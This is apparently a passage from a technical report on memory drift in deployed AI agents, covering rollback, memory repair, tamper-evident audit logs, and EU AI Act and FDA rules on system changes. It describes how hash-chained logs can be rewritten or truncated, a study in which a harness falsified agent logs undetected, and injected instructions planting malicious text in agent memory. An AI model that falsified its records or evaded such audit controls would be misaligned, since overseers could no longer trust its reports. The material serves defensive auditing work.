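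The risk of error adds up over rounds of testing, as it does over shops. For a series of tests with no fixed end, Lonkar gives the *j*th test a share 6α / (π²j²) of the total error allowance α. These shares add up to α however long the series runs. With α = 5%, the first test gets 3% and the tenth only 0.03%, so the tenth needs roughly twice as many cases under Lonkar's formula. The extra cases are worth running when deciding whether to adopt a release, because a false positive can put a bad change in 200 shops. For weekly monitoring, this method seems too strict, because a false alarm usually leads only to some extra runs.

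### Comparing memory with no memory during live work

Weekly probes show whether an agent has changed, but they can't stop it from using a bad note between rounds. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the memory-off comparison to decide, for each query, whether a stored fact should reach the agent.

Their system deals with facts that go stale before anyone updates the store. When feedback arrives on an answer, it calculates

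d = u(with memory) − u(without memory)

where *u* is how well each answer did, from 0 to 1. A negative *d* means that the memory did harm. Subtracting the no-memory score matters because an answer may also fail when the question is simply hard. The second answer can be generated in the background after the feedback arrives, so the user doesn't wait for it.

A bad result on one fact doesn't show whether other facts are wrong too. If a shop's returns address is out of date, its opening hours may still be right, or the shop may have moved and changed everything. RegimeCouncil therefore keeps two advisers. The local adviser uses only the last result for that fact, and the global adviser adds up the 32 most recent results for all facts. The system follows the local adviser unless the global one would have done better over the last eight results.

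Kang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using updated facts from a conversation benchmark and real historical changes from Wikidata and Wikipedia. The method beat the better of the two advisers in all 30 held-out settings, with a median gain of 7.3 percentage points on queries where the advisers disagreed. Over all queries in the main experiment, the gain was only 2.0 to 2.3 points in each of the four runs, and none of the confidence intervals clearly excluded zero. The pooled gain was 1.9 points, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1.

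The advantage was much larger when several facts went stale together. Accuracy on disagreements was then 94.2%, compared with 66.3% for a simpler rule that used the global adviser only when the local one had no information.

On a set of 16 facts, delaying each result by 96 queries turned the standard version's gain of 5.8 points into a loss of 24.4. A variant that relied on the global adviser for facts without a clear local result still gained 6.2 points. A complaint about a refund may arrive weeks after the decision, so the refund agent would need at least that variant. It would also need feedback that shows which decision was right, and a shopper's rating often doesn't show that.

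The system can only use or withhold memory; it doesn't repair the note. Its choices also change how the agent behaves, so the firm should lock the system's settings in the release and include the system in the pre-release tests.

### Why restoring the old release may not be enough

Tallam tested what remains after a partial rollback. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and had a written self-description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description with instructions to be concise and decisive, then gave the agent a series of messages from users who wanted speed and few caveats. The agent chose which messages to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

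Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace tasks showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7. One task involved an odd payment request just below the amount that requires a manual check.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
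| Decisive description with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that survived is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So an engineer who looked only at the restored description would have thought the rollback complete, while 68% of the change remained.

The experiment used only one model family and five tasks, with a model as judge. It also had no control agent that kept the careful description throughout and received the same messages. Those messages asked for speed, so such an agent might have become just as decisive without any edit. The result shows that memory can keep behaviour away from its baseline after a rollback, but not that the edit caused all of the remaining shift.

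Tallam's later pilot tested two small models from different providers on ten tasks and measured text distance instead of using a judge. The models' answers again stayed far from the baseline after the restoration. But the stored memory was 50 neutral technical questions and answers, and almost any extra text might have changed the wording of the models' answers. As Tallam acknowledges, the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

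### The rollback procedure

Suppose release 13 has run in ten shops for three days when the firm finds that the release rejects valid claims whenever a courier's report is late. In that time, the ten instances have written about 300 notes, and a nightly job has merged 40 of them into 12 older summaries. The rollback has to deal with these notes and summaries as well as the instructions.

1. **Stop the writes.** The firm makes the ten memories read-only, pauses the nightly job and sends new refund requests to staff. Otherwise the faulty release will go on adding entries while engineers remove them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining suspect state and recording where it came from before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

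2. **Restore the whole release.** All the parts go back together, including tool versions and retrieval settings. AWS's guidance is to return to a version that the team has designated as known to be good, since the previous version may have been live for only an hour. It sets a target of under five minutes and recommends a rehearsal every quarter. Until the memory is clean, the restored agent should read the snapshot from before the rollout. Tasks pinned to release 13 also have to move, and staff should check each one for actions already taken.

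3. **Find the affected entries.** A search for entries with "release 13" in the writer field finds the 300 notes. To find the 12 summaries, the firm has to follow the provenance links from those notes to everything that drew on them. Run records from the three days need a mark too, because the offline loop might otherwise turn the faulty refusals into a new candidate.

4. **Quarantine or rebuild.** *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws everything downstream of a bad entry first, then returns only replacements that have passed validation. The firm can rebuild the 12 summaries from their older sources. It can release a quarantined note if independent evidence supports it, such as an order record that confirms a delivery date.

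5. **Rerun the probes.** The firm tests the ten instances with memory on and off, compares them with release 12's approved results, and adds a probe for the late courier report. If memory-off results match but memory-on results don't, some affected entries remain. Writes resume only after both match.

This procedure is still unusual. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any rollback mechanism. The procedure's weakest point is step 3, because repair can depend on knowing where an entry came from. *MemTX* (2026) describes a design that automates much of the repair, but reports that it can't repair an entry whose origin nobody recorded.

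### Losing good memories with the bad

Clearing the ten memories completely would be much simpler. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had caused an agent running on GPT-4o to give a wrong answer. They specified the faulty memories for each repair method. Their own method traces what depended on those memories, keeps anything with independent support and reruns only the steps needed for the answer.

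The table also shows how many answers were still right when the agent received the same request again with the repaired memory. These figures combine the reported recovery and recurrence rates.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected and still right on a rerun | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
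| Trace and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace and rerun nearly all steps | 84.0% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Clearing all the memories did badly because the right answer often depended on a good one. Selective tracing corrected the most answers immediately, but the failure returned in 26.6% of those cases, mostly where the original fault was a stale fact. Rerunning nearly all the steps gave the most lasting repair, at about four times the cost. After an incident that involves payments, the extra model calls are probably worth it.

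These results provide little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. Of the 143 derived memories that the method considered, 141 still had trusted support, and it quarantined none of them. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and they injected the faults themselves, whereas a firm would first have to work out which memories were bad.

Going back to an old snapshot can also undo corrections and deletions. If a shop changed its returns address during the three days, the snapshot brings back the old one, and the agent may send parcels there. If a shopper asked the firm to delete their data, the snapshot may restore it. The firm has to reapply confirmed corrections and deletions before the agent uses the snapshot, even during an emergency. It can recover other useful facts by running the restored release's memory rules over the original conversations.

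### What no rollback can undo

Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an action that has already taken effect outside the system. The steps above deal mainly with stored facts. They don't include telling a shopper that the agent wrongly refused a claim under release 13, or recovering a refund it should not have paid.

To do this, the firm needs a list of every action the faulty release took, drawn from the payment log and the conversations. Staff can reopen wrong refusals and pay those shoppers, although some will already have bought from another shop or left a bad review. Wrong payments are harder to correct because a refund may become irreversible once it settles. MemTX can't represent this change because it labels each tool in advance as reversible or not. Even where the firm could legally ask for the money back,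 it may prefer to absorb a $60 loss rather than argue with a customer.

Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a candidate goes live and putting stricter controls on them. In the first ten shops, the firm could wait a day before paying any refund that release 13 approves. Shoppers would get their money later, but if the firm rolled the release back within that day, it could still cancel the payments.

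## Keeping records that show the two loops stayed apart

To clean up after release 13, the firm had to be able to search for everything that release had written. The same records matter when someone outside the firm asks questions. Suppose all 200 shops now run release 14, with a corrected courier line. The owner of shop 14 complains that the agent paid $80 for a broken mirror without opening the courier's report. The firm replies that it changes its agents only through tested releases.

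An investigator who wasn't present when the agent made a payment has to find out what the agent knew at the time, who or what wrote that information, and which release was running. If the agent's general behaviour had changed, the investigator also needs to know which approval permitted the change.

### Four kinds of record

The firm has to record the answers at the time, because the memory store may be different a week later. Several fields below use a hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does.

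| Record | Fields | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Memory write | Entry and version, text, hash, time, writer, sources (including older entries), kind, scope, release | Who or what wrote the information |
| Memory read | Time, task, search query, versions retrieved, text that reached the model's input | What the agent knew |
| Action | Time, tool, exact arguments, result, release, hash of all settings, links to the read records | What the agent did, and under which release |
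| Promotion | Old and new hash of every changed item, test results, approver, time, instances covered | Which approval permitted a general change |

The record of each memory read needs version numbers, because an entry's text may change later. It also needs the text that reached the model, since a length limit may have cut an entry short. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording whether each entry was still valid when it was read, with links to the tool calls and memory updates that followed.

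An action record without arguments would show that the agent paid a refund, but not how much or for which order. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found this omission in a draft internet standard for agent authorization, whose minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

Who writes a record matters as much as which fields it contains. In a hypothetical case Zhao wrote for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of one. That email breaks the firm's policy even if the user meant to approve it. A line in the refund agent's log saying "the owner approved this" is equally weak evidence, so the release system should write promotion records, never the agent.

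### Tracing one refund backwards

The investigator starts with the payment for the mirror and follows the links.

1. The action record shows that on 20 June shop 14's instance paid $80 on order 3307 under release 14. No earlier action in the task opened the courier's report.
2. Release 14's instructions require the report. The promotion record shows that the head of payments approved that line on 11 June, with the test results attached. The release therefore doesn't explain the missing check.
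3. The read record lists four memory entries. One is version 3 of entry 58: "Courier reports for mirrors come late, so pay without them."
4. The write record for that version gives the nightly merge job as the writer and entries 31 and 44 as its sources.
5. The write records for those two entries lead to messages from two shoppers, who each complained about a late report.

The job merged two accurate complaints into an instruction. No promotion record covers that instruction, so it bypassed the offline loop. If release 14 itself had told the agent to skip reports for mirrors, the trail would have ended at step 2 with an approver and tests.

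### Why retrieval doesn't prove influence

The records show that entry 58 was in the agent's input, but not that it caused the payment. In the invented test results for the courier line, the agent still skipped the report in 15% of claims, so it might have skipped this one anyway.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) measured how often agents use the memory entries they retrieve, using 8,000 recorded runs in which a coding agent worked with one of three memory systems. A language model read each run and judged whether a retrieved entry was relevant, whether it told the agent anything new, and whether a later action drew on it. An action that matched an entry didn't count as use if the agent could have got the idea from the task or had already planned it.

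Between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries went unused, depending on the system. Of the 714 entries the agent did act on, 421 helped and 16 did harm. The judge couldn't determine the effect of another 213, even with access to the full run. Xu and colleagues describe their verdicts as observations of what happened in a run, which can't show what the agent would have done without the entry. An entry can also influence an agent without leaving a visible trace, as the private anecdotes did in the tool-drift experiments.

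Entry 58 is therefore a possible cause. The firm can test this by replaying the claim with and without the entry, as it would when tracing drift. Even a clear difference would show only that the entry makes skipping more likely, because no rerun can establish what caused one particular choice.

### Chaining the records together

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the records since the payment. The first protection is append-only storage, in which software can add records but can't change or delete them. If a record contains a mistake, the correction goes in as a new record.

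Administrators can sometimes get around that restriction, so many logs also use a hash chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, builds its chain like this:

1. Each record gets a number, *i*, one higher than the last.
2. The software takes the hash of the previous record, the new number and the new record's fields, and hashes them together:

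   hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁, i, recordᵢ )

3. It stores both the previous hash and the new one with the record.
4. A checker recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

For the mirror refund, part of the chain might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| No. | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Shopper's complaint stored as entry 31 | 90aa | 7c1e |
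| 502 | Merge job writes version 3 of entry 58 | 7c1e | b940 |
| 503 | Agent pays $80 on order 3307 | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose someone edits record 502 so that the shop's owner appears as the writer. The record's hash changes to, say, e613, but record 503 still contains b940. To hide the edit, the person would have to replace b940 too, which changes the hash of record 503 and of every record after it.

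Someone with full control of the log can rewrite the chain from any point and recompute the rest. They can also cut off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own log, where one administrator controls both the records and the checker.

The remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of records to a separate party at regular intervals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the log stays within the firm's own systems, outsiders still have to trust the firm. Records added since the last handover can still be removed without detection. If the refund firm receives 4,000 requests a day and hands over a hash every hour, someone could remove the records of about 170 requests this way. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) limits this gap to one cycle of the agent's loop by authenticating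 the length of the log at every cycle.

With an outside copy of the hash, the chain proves that the records up to that point haven't changed since the handover, but not that they were true or complete to begin with. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which is designed to make agent logs tamper-evident, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### Why the agent's own log isn't enough

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness, which also keeps the log, so that it falsified entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

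Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, leaving logs with no visible sign of a problem.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, one model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered logs.

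A second, independent log worked much better. The researchers recorded the traffic between harness and model, along with every process started and file changed, in a place the harness couldn't reach. They then compared the two logs, treating anything missing from the harness's log as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or alteration. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. But the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the comparison initially missed fabrications that repeated a genuine sentence from the log.

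The refund firm already has a second log of payments, kept by the payment company. Every payment in that log should appear in the action records, and vice versa. The service that stores memory entries should write the memory records, so that they don't depend on the agent's account of what it saved.

The agent must not be able to edit any of these logs. It reads messages from strangers, and a message could contain an instruction to delete a record. A job that tidies the agent's files could also accidentally remove log entries as duplicates. The software around the agent should therefore write to these logs under a separate account that the agent can't use.

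It is safer if the agent can't read the log either. If the agent consults the log while it works, the log becomes another runtime memory, with no check on what goes into it.

### Anthropic's memory stores

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a product that keeps many of these records. In Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents, each session starts without memory unless a developer attaches a memory store. The store is a collection of text files that the agent can open and edit with ordinary file tools. The feature is in beta.

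Every change to a file creates a new version, which nobody can edit except to redact it. Versions remain even if the agent or a developer deletes the file. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records whether the change was made by a session, a person, a service account (an identity for software) or an API key (which a program uses to identify itself). When an agent makes a change, the version gives the session but not the person who started it, so an investigator has to look up the session to find out who that was.

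| Need | What the product provides | What the firm has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Write records | A version for each change, with its writer, time and content hash | Sources and release, if the firm wants them in the entry |
| Read records | Tool calls in the session's event stream | Links from each read to the version and the later action |
| Protection from the agent | Read-only access, which the file system enforces | The setting itself, because stores allow writing by default |
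| Rollback | Old versions that a developer can copy back as a new version | A procedure for entries derived from the bad one |
| Long-term history | Versions for at least 30 days, and longer for recent versions of files still in use | Regular exports |

According to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, deleting an entire store also deletes its version history, so the firm should restrict who can delete stores. The documentation describes a hash for each version's content but no chain linking the versions, so a firm that wants a chain would have to build it from the exports.

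The firm could attach two stores to each of the refund agent's sessions, a read-only one for the approved guidance and a writable one for the shop's facts. If only the release system's service account may change the guidance, any version of the guidance with a different writer is a breach.

The release system can also make each update conditional on the hash of the text it replaces, an option described in Anthropic's *Memories*. The service then rejects the update if the text has changed since the tests.

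#### A version history is not an approval

Each change creates a version when it takes effect, and the documentation doesn't require anyone to approve the change first. Suppose all 200 shops share one writable store. At 10:00 one session writes "offer refunds early", and at 10:01 another session reads it. The history records the exact text, time and session, but the shops are acting on a rule nobody has tested.

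The default setting makes this easier. Anthropic warned in an earlier edition of the guide that an attacker's instructions could lead an agent to save malicious text in a writable store, and that later sessions would treat that text as trusted memory.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, presents learning without a release as an advantage. It reports that Netflix's agents carry insights and corrections between sessions, so people don't have to update prompts and skills by hand. Rakuten says its agents make 97% fewer first-pass errors because they learn from every session, and it considers the learning under control because it can observe it. These are customers' claims without a published method, but the benefit may well be real. A firm that can observe a bad lesson can remove it more easily, but usually only after some agents have used it.

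### The separation test

The refund firm can now check its claim that it changes its agents only through releases. Under Zhao's method, the firm makes the claim precise before anyone looks at the records. It specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, which records will be used and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Its claim becomes: "Between 1 and 30 June, every change to the behaviour-setting state of all 200 instances matched a promotion record in the release system."

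Behaviour-setting state means everything that the firm's inventory says may change only by release, including any lessons in memory. For each item *x*, let h(x, t) be its hash on date *t*. The items to explain are

D = { x : h(x, 1 June) ≠ h(x, 30 June) }

An item added or removed between the two dates has a blank hash for one of them. Every item in D needs a promotion record that leads from its old hash to its new one. If several releases changed the item, the new hash in each record must match the old hash in the next. Any difference that these records don't account for is a breach.

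| Difference | Matching record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected courier line in the instructions | Release 14, approved on 11 June | Matched |
| Eight notes retrieved per task instead of four | None | Breach |
| New version of the refund tool | Release 14, but with a different hash | Breach |
| "Pay without them" in shop 14's entry 58 | None | Breach |
| New returns address for shop 14 | Memory write record; no promotion needed | Allowed at runtime |

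A single breach contradicts the firm's claim if the promotion log for June is complete. If the log has gaps, an approval that seems to be missing may have been given and its record lost. To support the claim, the firm needs a complete inventory and must match every difference to an approval. If it has lost the hash of the summarising prompt for one date and found no breach elsewhere, its records can't establish whether the claim is true.

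Comparing the settings on two dates misses a change that someone made and reversed in between, for example on 5 June and 9 June. To find such changes, the reviewer can look for action records whose settings hash matches no approved release. Emergency steps, such as revoking a credential or restoring release 12, also need a brief promotion record, or the test will report them as breaches.

If an outside company runs the model, the firm can't hash its weights. It has to rely on the provider's version identifier and on repeated probes with memory turned off, which could reveal that the model changed even though its identifier didn't.

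The test is exact for settings and files but much less exact for memory. Software can confirm that each new entry has a write record and a permitted kind, but someone still has to look for rules that the memory check mislabelled as facts. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen entries and find no rules, up to about 1% of all entries could still be rules, as with the 300 error-free tests before a release. That is almost 600 of the 60,000 notes that the 200 shops write in June.

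The check can also pass when behaviour has changed, because accurate notes can shift behaviour without producing any unmatched difference. The firm therefore needs the live probes as well.

### When someone asks for erasure

One of the shoppers who complained about a late report may ask the firm to delete her data. Her words could be in the original conversation, entry 31, the merged entry, the read records and several backups.

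France's data-protection regulator (CNIL) and its national council for AI (CIANum) write in an exploratory note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), that data are difficult to erase completely and traceably once they pass between several agents, memories and outside services. In their example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still holds the contents.

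The note recommends that users be able to reconstruct each task, including the personal data it used, the agents and services involved, and the order of events. It also recommends separate memories of limited size whose contents expire automatically. Both suggestions are sensible, but they conflict, because a detailed record of the personal data in a task is another copy of those data. CNIL and CIANum consider the wider problem of data protection for agents unresolved. Spain's regulator also recommends separate compartments, retention periods and sanitisation for agent memory, according to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

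One compromise is to remove the content but keep a record of who wrote it and when. Anthropic's product does this when a developer redacts a version, deleting the text, file path, size and content hash. The developer can't redact the current version of a live file until they have replaced that version or deleted the file.

*aiAuthZ* uses a chain that covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself, so the system can clear old encrypted content and the chain still passes its check. But if the erased text was just a phone number, someone could recover it from the remaining hash by hashing every possible number until one matched. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each hash and destroying that value together with the text.

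Metadata can identify people too. A session number linked to an order can also be traced to the shopper who placed it, so the firm may have to remove that link as well. Whether the remaining record satisfies the law depends on the case.

The other compromise is short retention, which limits how much personal data the firm holds but can prevent late investigations. If the firm deletes all its records after 30 days, it can't trace a December refund to a note from January. Keeping some records longer than others would help. Promotion records and the hashes of instructions contain no shopper data, so the firm can keep them for years and use them to run most of the separation test. It could delete the text of ordinary conversations after a few weeks, and keep records of disputed cases longer where the law allows or requires it.

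Erasure does more damage to the trace of a single decision. If the firm redacted both shoppers' messages and the entries based on them, it could still trace the mirror refund to the nightly merge job, but nobody could check whether the job had distorted what the shoppers wrote.

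## What regulators ask when an approved system changes

The refund firm can decide for itself which changes need a release, but a firm that sells medical software can't decide alone, because the law may require a new assessment when the product changes. The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical devices that use AI both deal directly with this problem.

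Suppose the firm adapts its agent for 200 clinics that treat heart failure. Patients send in their weight every day, because a sudden gain can mean that fluid is building up. The agent's instructions are to alert a nurse the same day if a patient gains more than 2 kg in three days. Three things then change:

- **A fact about one user:** one instance notes that Mr Hale weighs himself in the evening at weekends.
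- **A shared lesson:** all 200 instances start to read the note "Weight gained over a holiday weekend is usually from salty food, so wait a day."
- **A revised instruction:** a new release lowers the limit from 2 kg to 1.5 kg.

### Which systems the EU rules cover

The AI Act's provisions on change apply to high-risk systems. Some are regulated products, or safety parts of such products, that need an outside assessment. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Refunding a broken lamp isn't a listed purpose, so these duties probably don't apply to the original refund agent. The clinic agent would be high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, which the example assumes.

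The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under product law, such as the clinic agent. Systems already on the market have a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. The recital on this point doesn't specify whether accumulating new lessons in memory changes an agent's design.

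A system can also become high-risk after its sale. A shop that set up the refund agent to decide which shoppers may buy on credit could become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's legal duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't fit an agent that drifts into such a use by itself. The think-tank paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

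### What counts as a substantial modification

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definition in Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system goes on the market or into service.
2. The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.
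3. It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

The requirements include risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system counts as new after a substantial modification and needs a new conformity assessment.

The EU's general product guidance, which CERRE uses for comparison, allows a manufacturer to skip testing anything the modification didn't affect. This would help less with an agent, because a lesson can affect any task in which the agent retrieves it, and the firm would need tests to find out which tasks the lesson hadn't affected.

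Article 43(4), which SpringLex reproduces, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system and its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A line such as "the agent keeps notes" probably wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't limit how the notes may change performance. CERRE likewise reads the exception as covering only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

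The revised instruction is the easiest of the three changes to classify. Lowering the limit to 1.5 kg changes the system, and CERRE lists revised system prompts among the changes that can alter a system's risks. If the initial assessment planned for limits between 1.5 and 2.5 kg and covered their effects, the new limit isn't a substantial modification. Otherwise, it is substantial only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose. It could affect compliance if, for example, nurses received so many alerts that they could no longer oversee the agent properly.

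A staged rollout may still fall under these rules. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that giving some users an updated version of a live service could count as either development or deployment. Article 60 provides a separate route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. In 2026, the European Union extended this route to products such as the clinic agent.

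### Can accumulated memory be a substantial modification?

The Act has no rule specifically about an agent's memory, but its definition of a substantial modification isn't limited to changes in a model's weights or changes that a person makes. Article 43(4) provides for systems that change themselves, so an agent's notes don't require a new assessment if the provider planned for and documented their effects.

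An agent's memory is also unlikely to cause a substantial modification by changing the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent's notes don't alter those documents, so they would normally count as a substantial modification only if they affected the system's compliance.

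It is open to interpretation whether a note changes the system at all. Article 3(33) defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. A note in the agent's context fits that definition. On this reading, notes are like weight readings, and even 10,000 of them would not change the system.

The opposite reading relies on Recital 128, which describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The lesson about salty food fits that description because the same weight gain now leads to a different action. If only changes to the model's parameters counted, the firm could avoid the rule by storing a lesson as text instead of training it into the model.

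The second reading seems better for lessons, and the first for most facts about one patient. Mr Hale's note falls between them because it is a plain fact, but one the agent may use to explain away a real weight gain.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose the firm assesses the clinic agent and finds that it alerts a nurse the same day about 98% of deteriorating patients, and the firm promises at least 97% in its documentation. One clinic's instance then writes 40 notes, each of which lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points. Together, they bring it down to 94%. Feng and colleagues' simulations showed the same kind of slow decline.

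CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, while weighing the extra work for providers. This is a proposal for future guidance, and the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE's paper appeared in June 2026. The Act doesn't expressly require such a check, but Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* assessment, which is a reason to compare the agent with the version the firm first assessed.

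It is also unclear who would be responsible. Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A nurse who corrects the clinic agent every day helps shape its memory without intending to modify a medical device.

### Logs, feedback loops and monitoring

Even if memory never counts as a substantial modification, other duties in the Act affect it. The rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and possible substantial modifications, and events needed for monitoring.

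Article 12(2) doesn't mention memory writes. But if notes can contribute to a substantial modification, a log without them would leave out evidence of how it happened, so the cautious choice is to record them. The refund firm's records of writes, reads, actions and promotions would be a good start, though erasure requests limit what personal data the firm can keep.

Under paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The clinic agent could create such a feedback loop by storing its own wrong decisions and copying them later, as the agents in Xiong and colleagues' experiments did.

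Both the paragraph and the exception in Article 43(4) apply to systems that "continue to learn". A firm could hardly rely on the exception while arguing that the paragraph doesn't apply because its agent's weights are fixed.

Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. The provider has to collect and review experience from the system's use to tell when it needs immediate correction. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027, with an optional template for the monitoring plan. Running a probe set on copies of the clinics' memories would fit the monitoring duty well, though the definition of monitoring doesn't prescribe a particular test.

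Monitoring also has to cover changes in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor updates the software that scores patients' risk before surgery. The update follows a plan set in advance, but another vendor's warning system relies on those scores and may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. The clinic agent would have the same problem if its memory held old risk scores and the scoring scale changed.

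### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer may need a new application to the FDA each time it significantly modifies an authorised device. It can avoid this by describing future changes in a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises those changes, the manufacturer can make them without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

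According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) after any of three kinds of authorisation: 510(k) clearance, for devices similar to one already on the market; de novo authorisation, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices.

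The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. The FDA issued an earlier final version in December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that version much like the draft, except that it covered AI-enabled functions in general, not just machine learning.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises. For the clinic agent, they might look like this:

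| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of planned changes | The weight limit for alerting a nurse may move between 1.5 and 2.5 kg |
| Protocol for developing, testing and introducing them | Test the old and new limits on the same 3,000 past cases; reject the new limit if it misses more deteriorating patients; begin with ten clinics |
| Impact assessment | A lower limit finds more patients early but causes more false alarms, so the firm caps the number of alerts per nurse |

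The protocol resembles the refund firm's own test and approval step, but the FDA reviews the method before the manufacturer has a particular change to test, so the manufacturer learns whether the regulator accepts the plan before using it. Under the AI Act, a provider may plan for a kind of change in its assessment and find out only later that an authority reads the exception more narrowly.

### The three changes under both regimes

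| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Hale's weighing habits | Probably input data, or a planned change if the documentation covers such notes | Probably normal use, if the authorised device already stores facts of this kind |
| Shared lesson about holiday weekends | Probably a change to the system; substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance | Probably a modification; if significant, it needs an authorised plan that covers it or a new application |
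| Limit lowered to 1.5 kg | A change to the system; substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Allowed under the plan above if it passes the protocol; without a plan, a significant change needs a new application |

The entries marked "probably" are interpretations. The shared lesson carries the most legal risk because it changes decisions in all 200 clinics and may delay care. Sending it through the offline loop gives the firm time to check whether the plan covers it. The firm's own approval doesn't replace a conformity assessment or an FDA decision, however good its tests are.

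### Can a plan made in advance cover a general agent?

Plans of this kind work best for narrow devices. If a program only looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, its manufacturer can plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and measure the same error rates each time. An agent's next lesson could be about anything a patient mentions, such as bathroom scales or bank holidays, so nobody can list all the lessons in advance. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so they have no assessed baseline for comparison.

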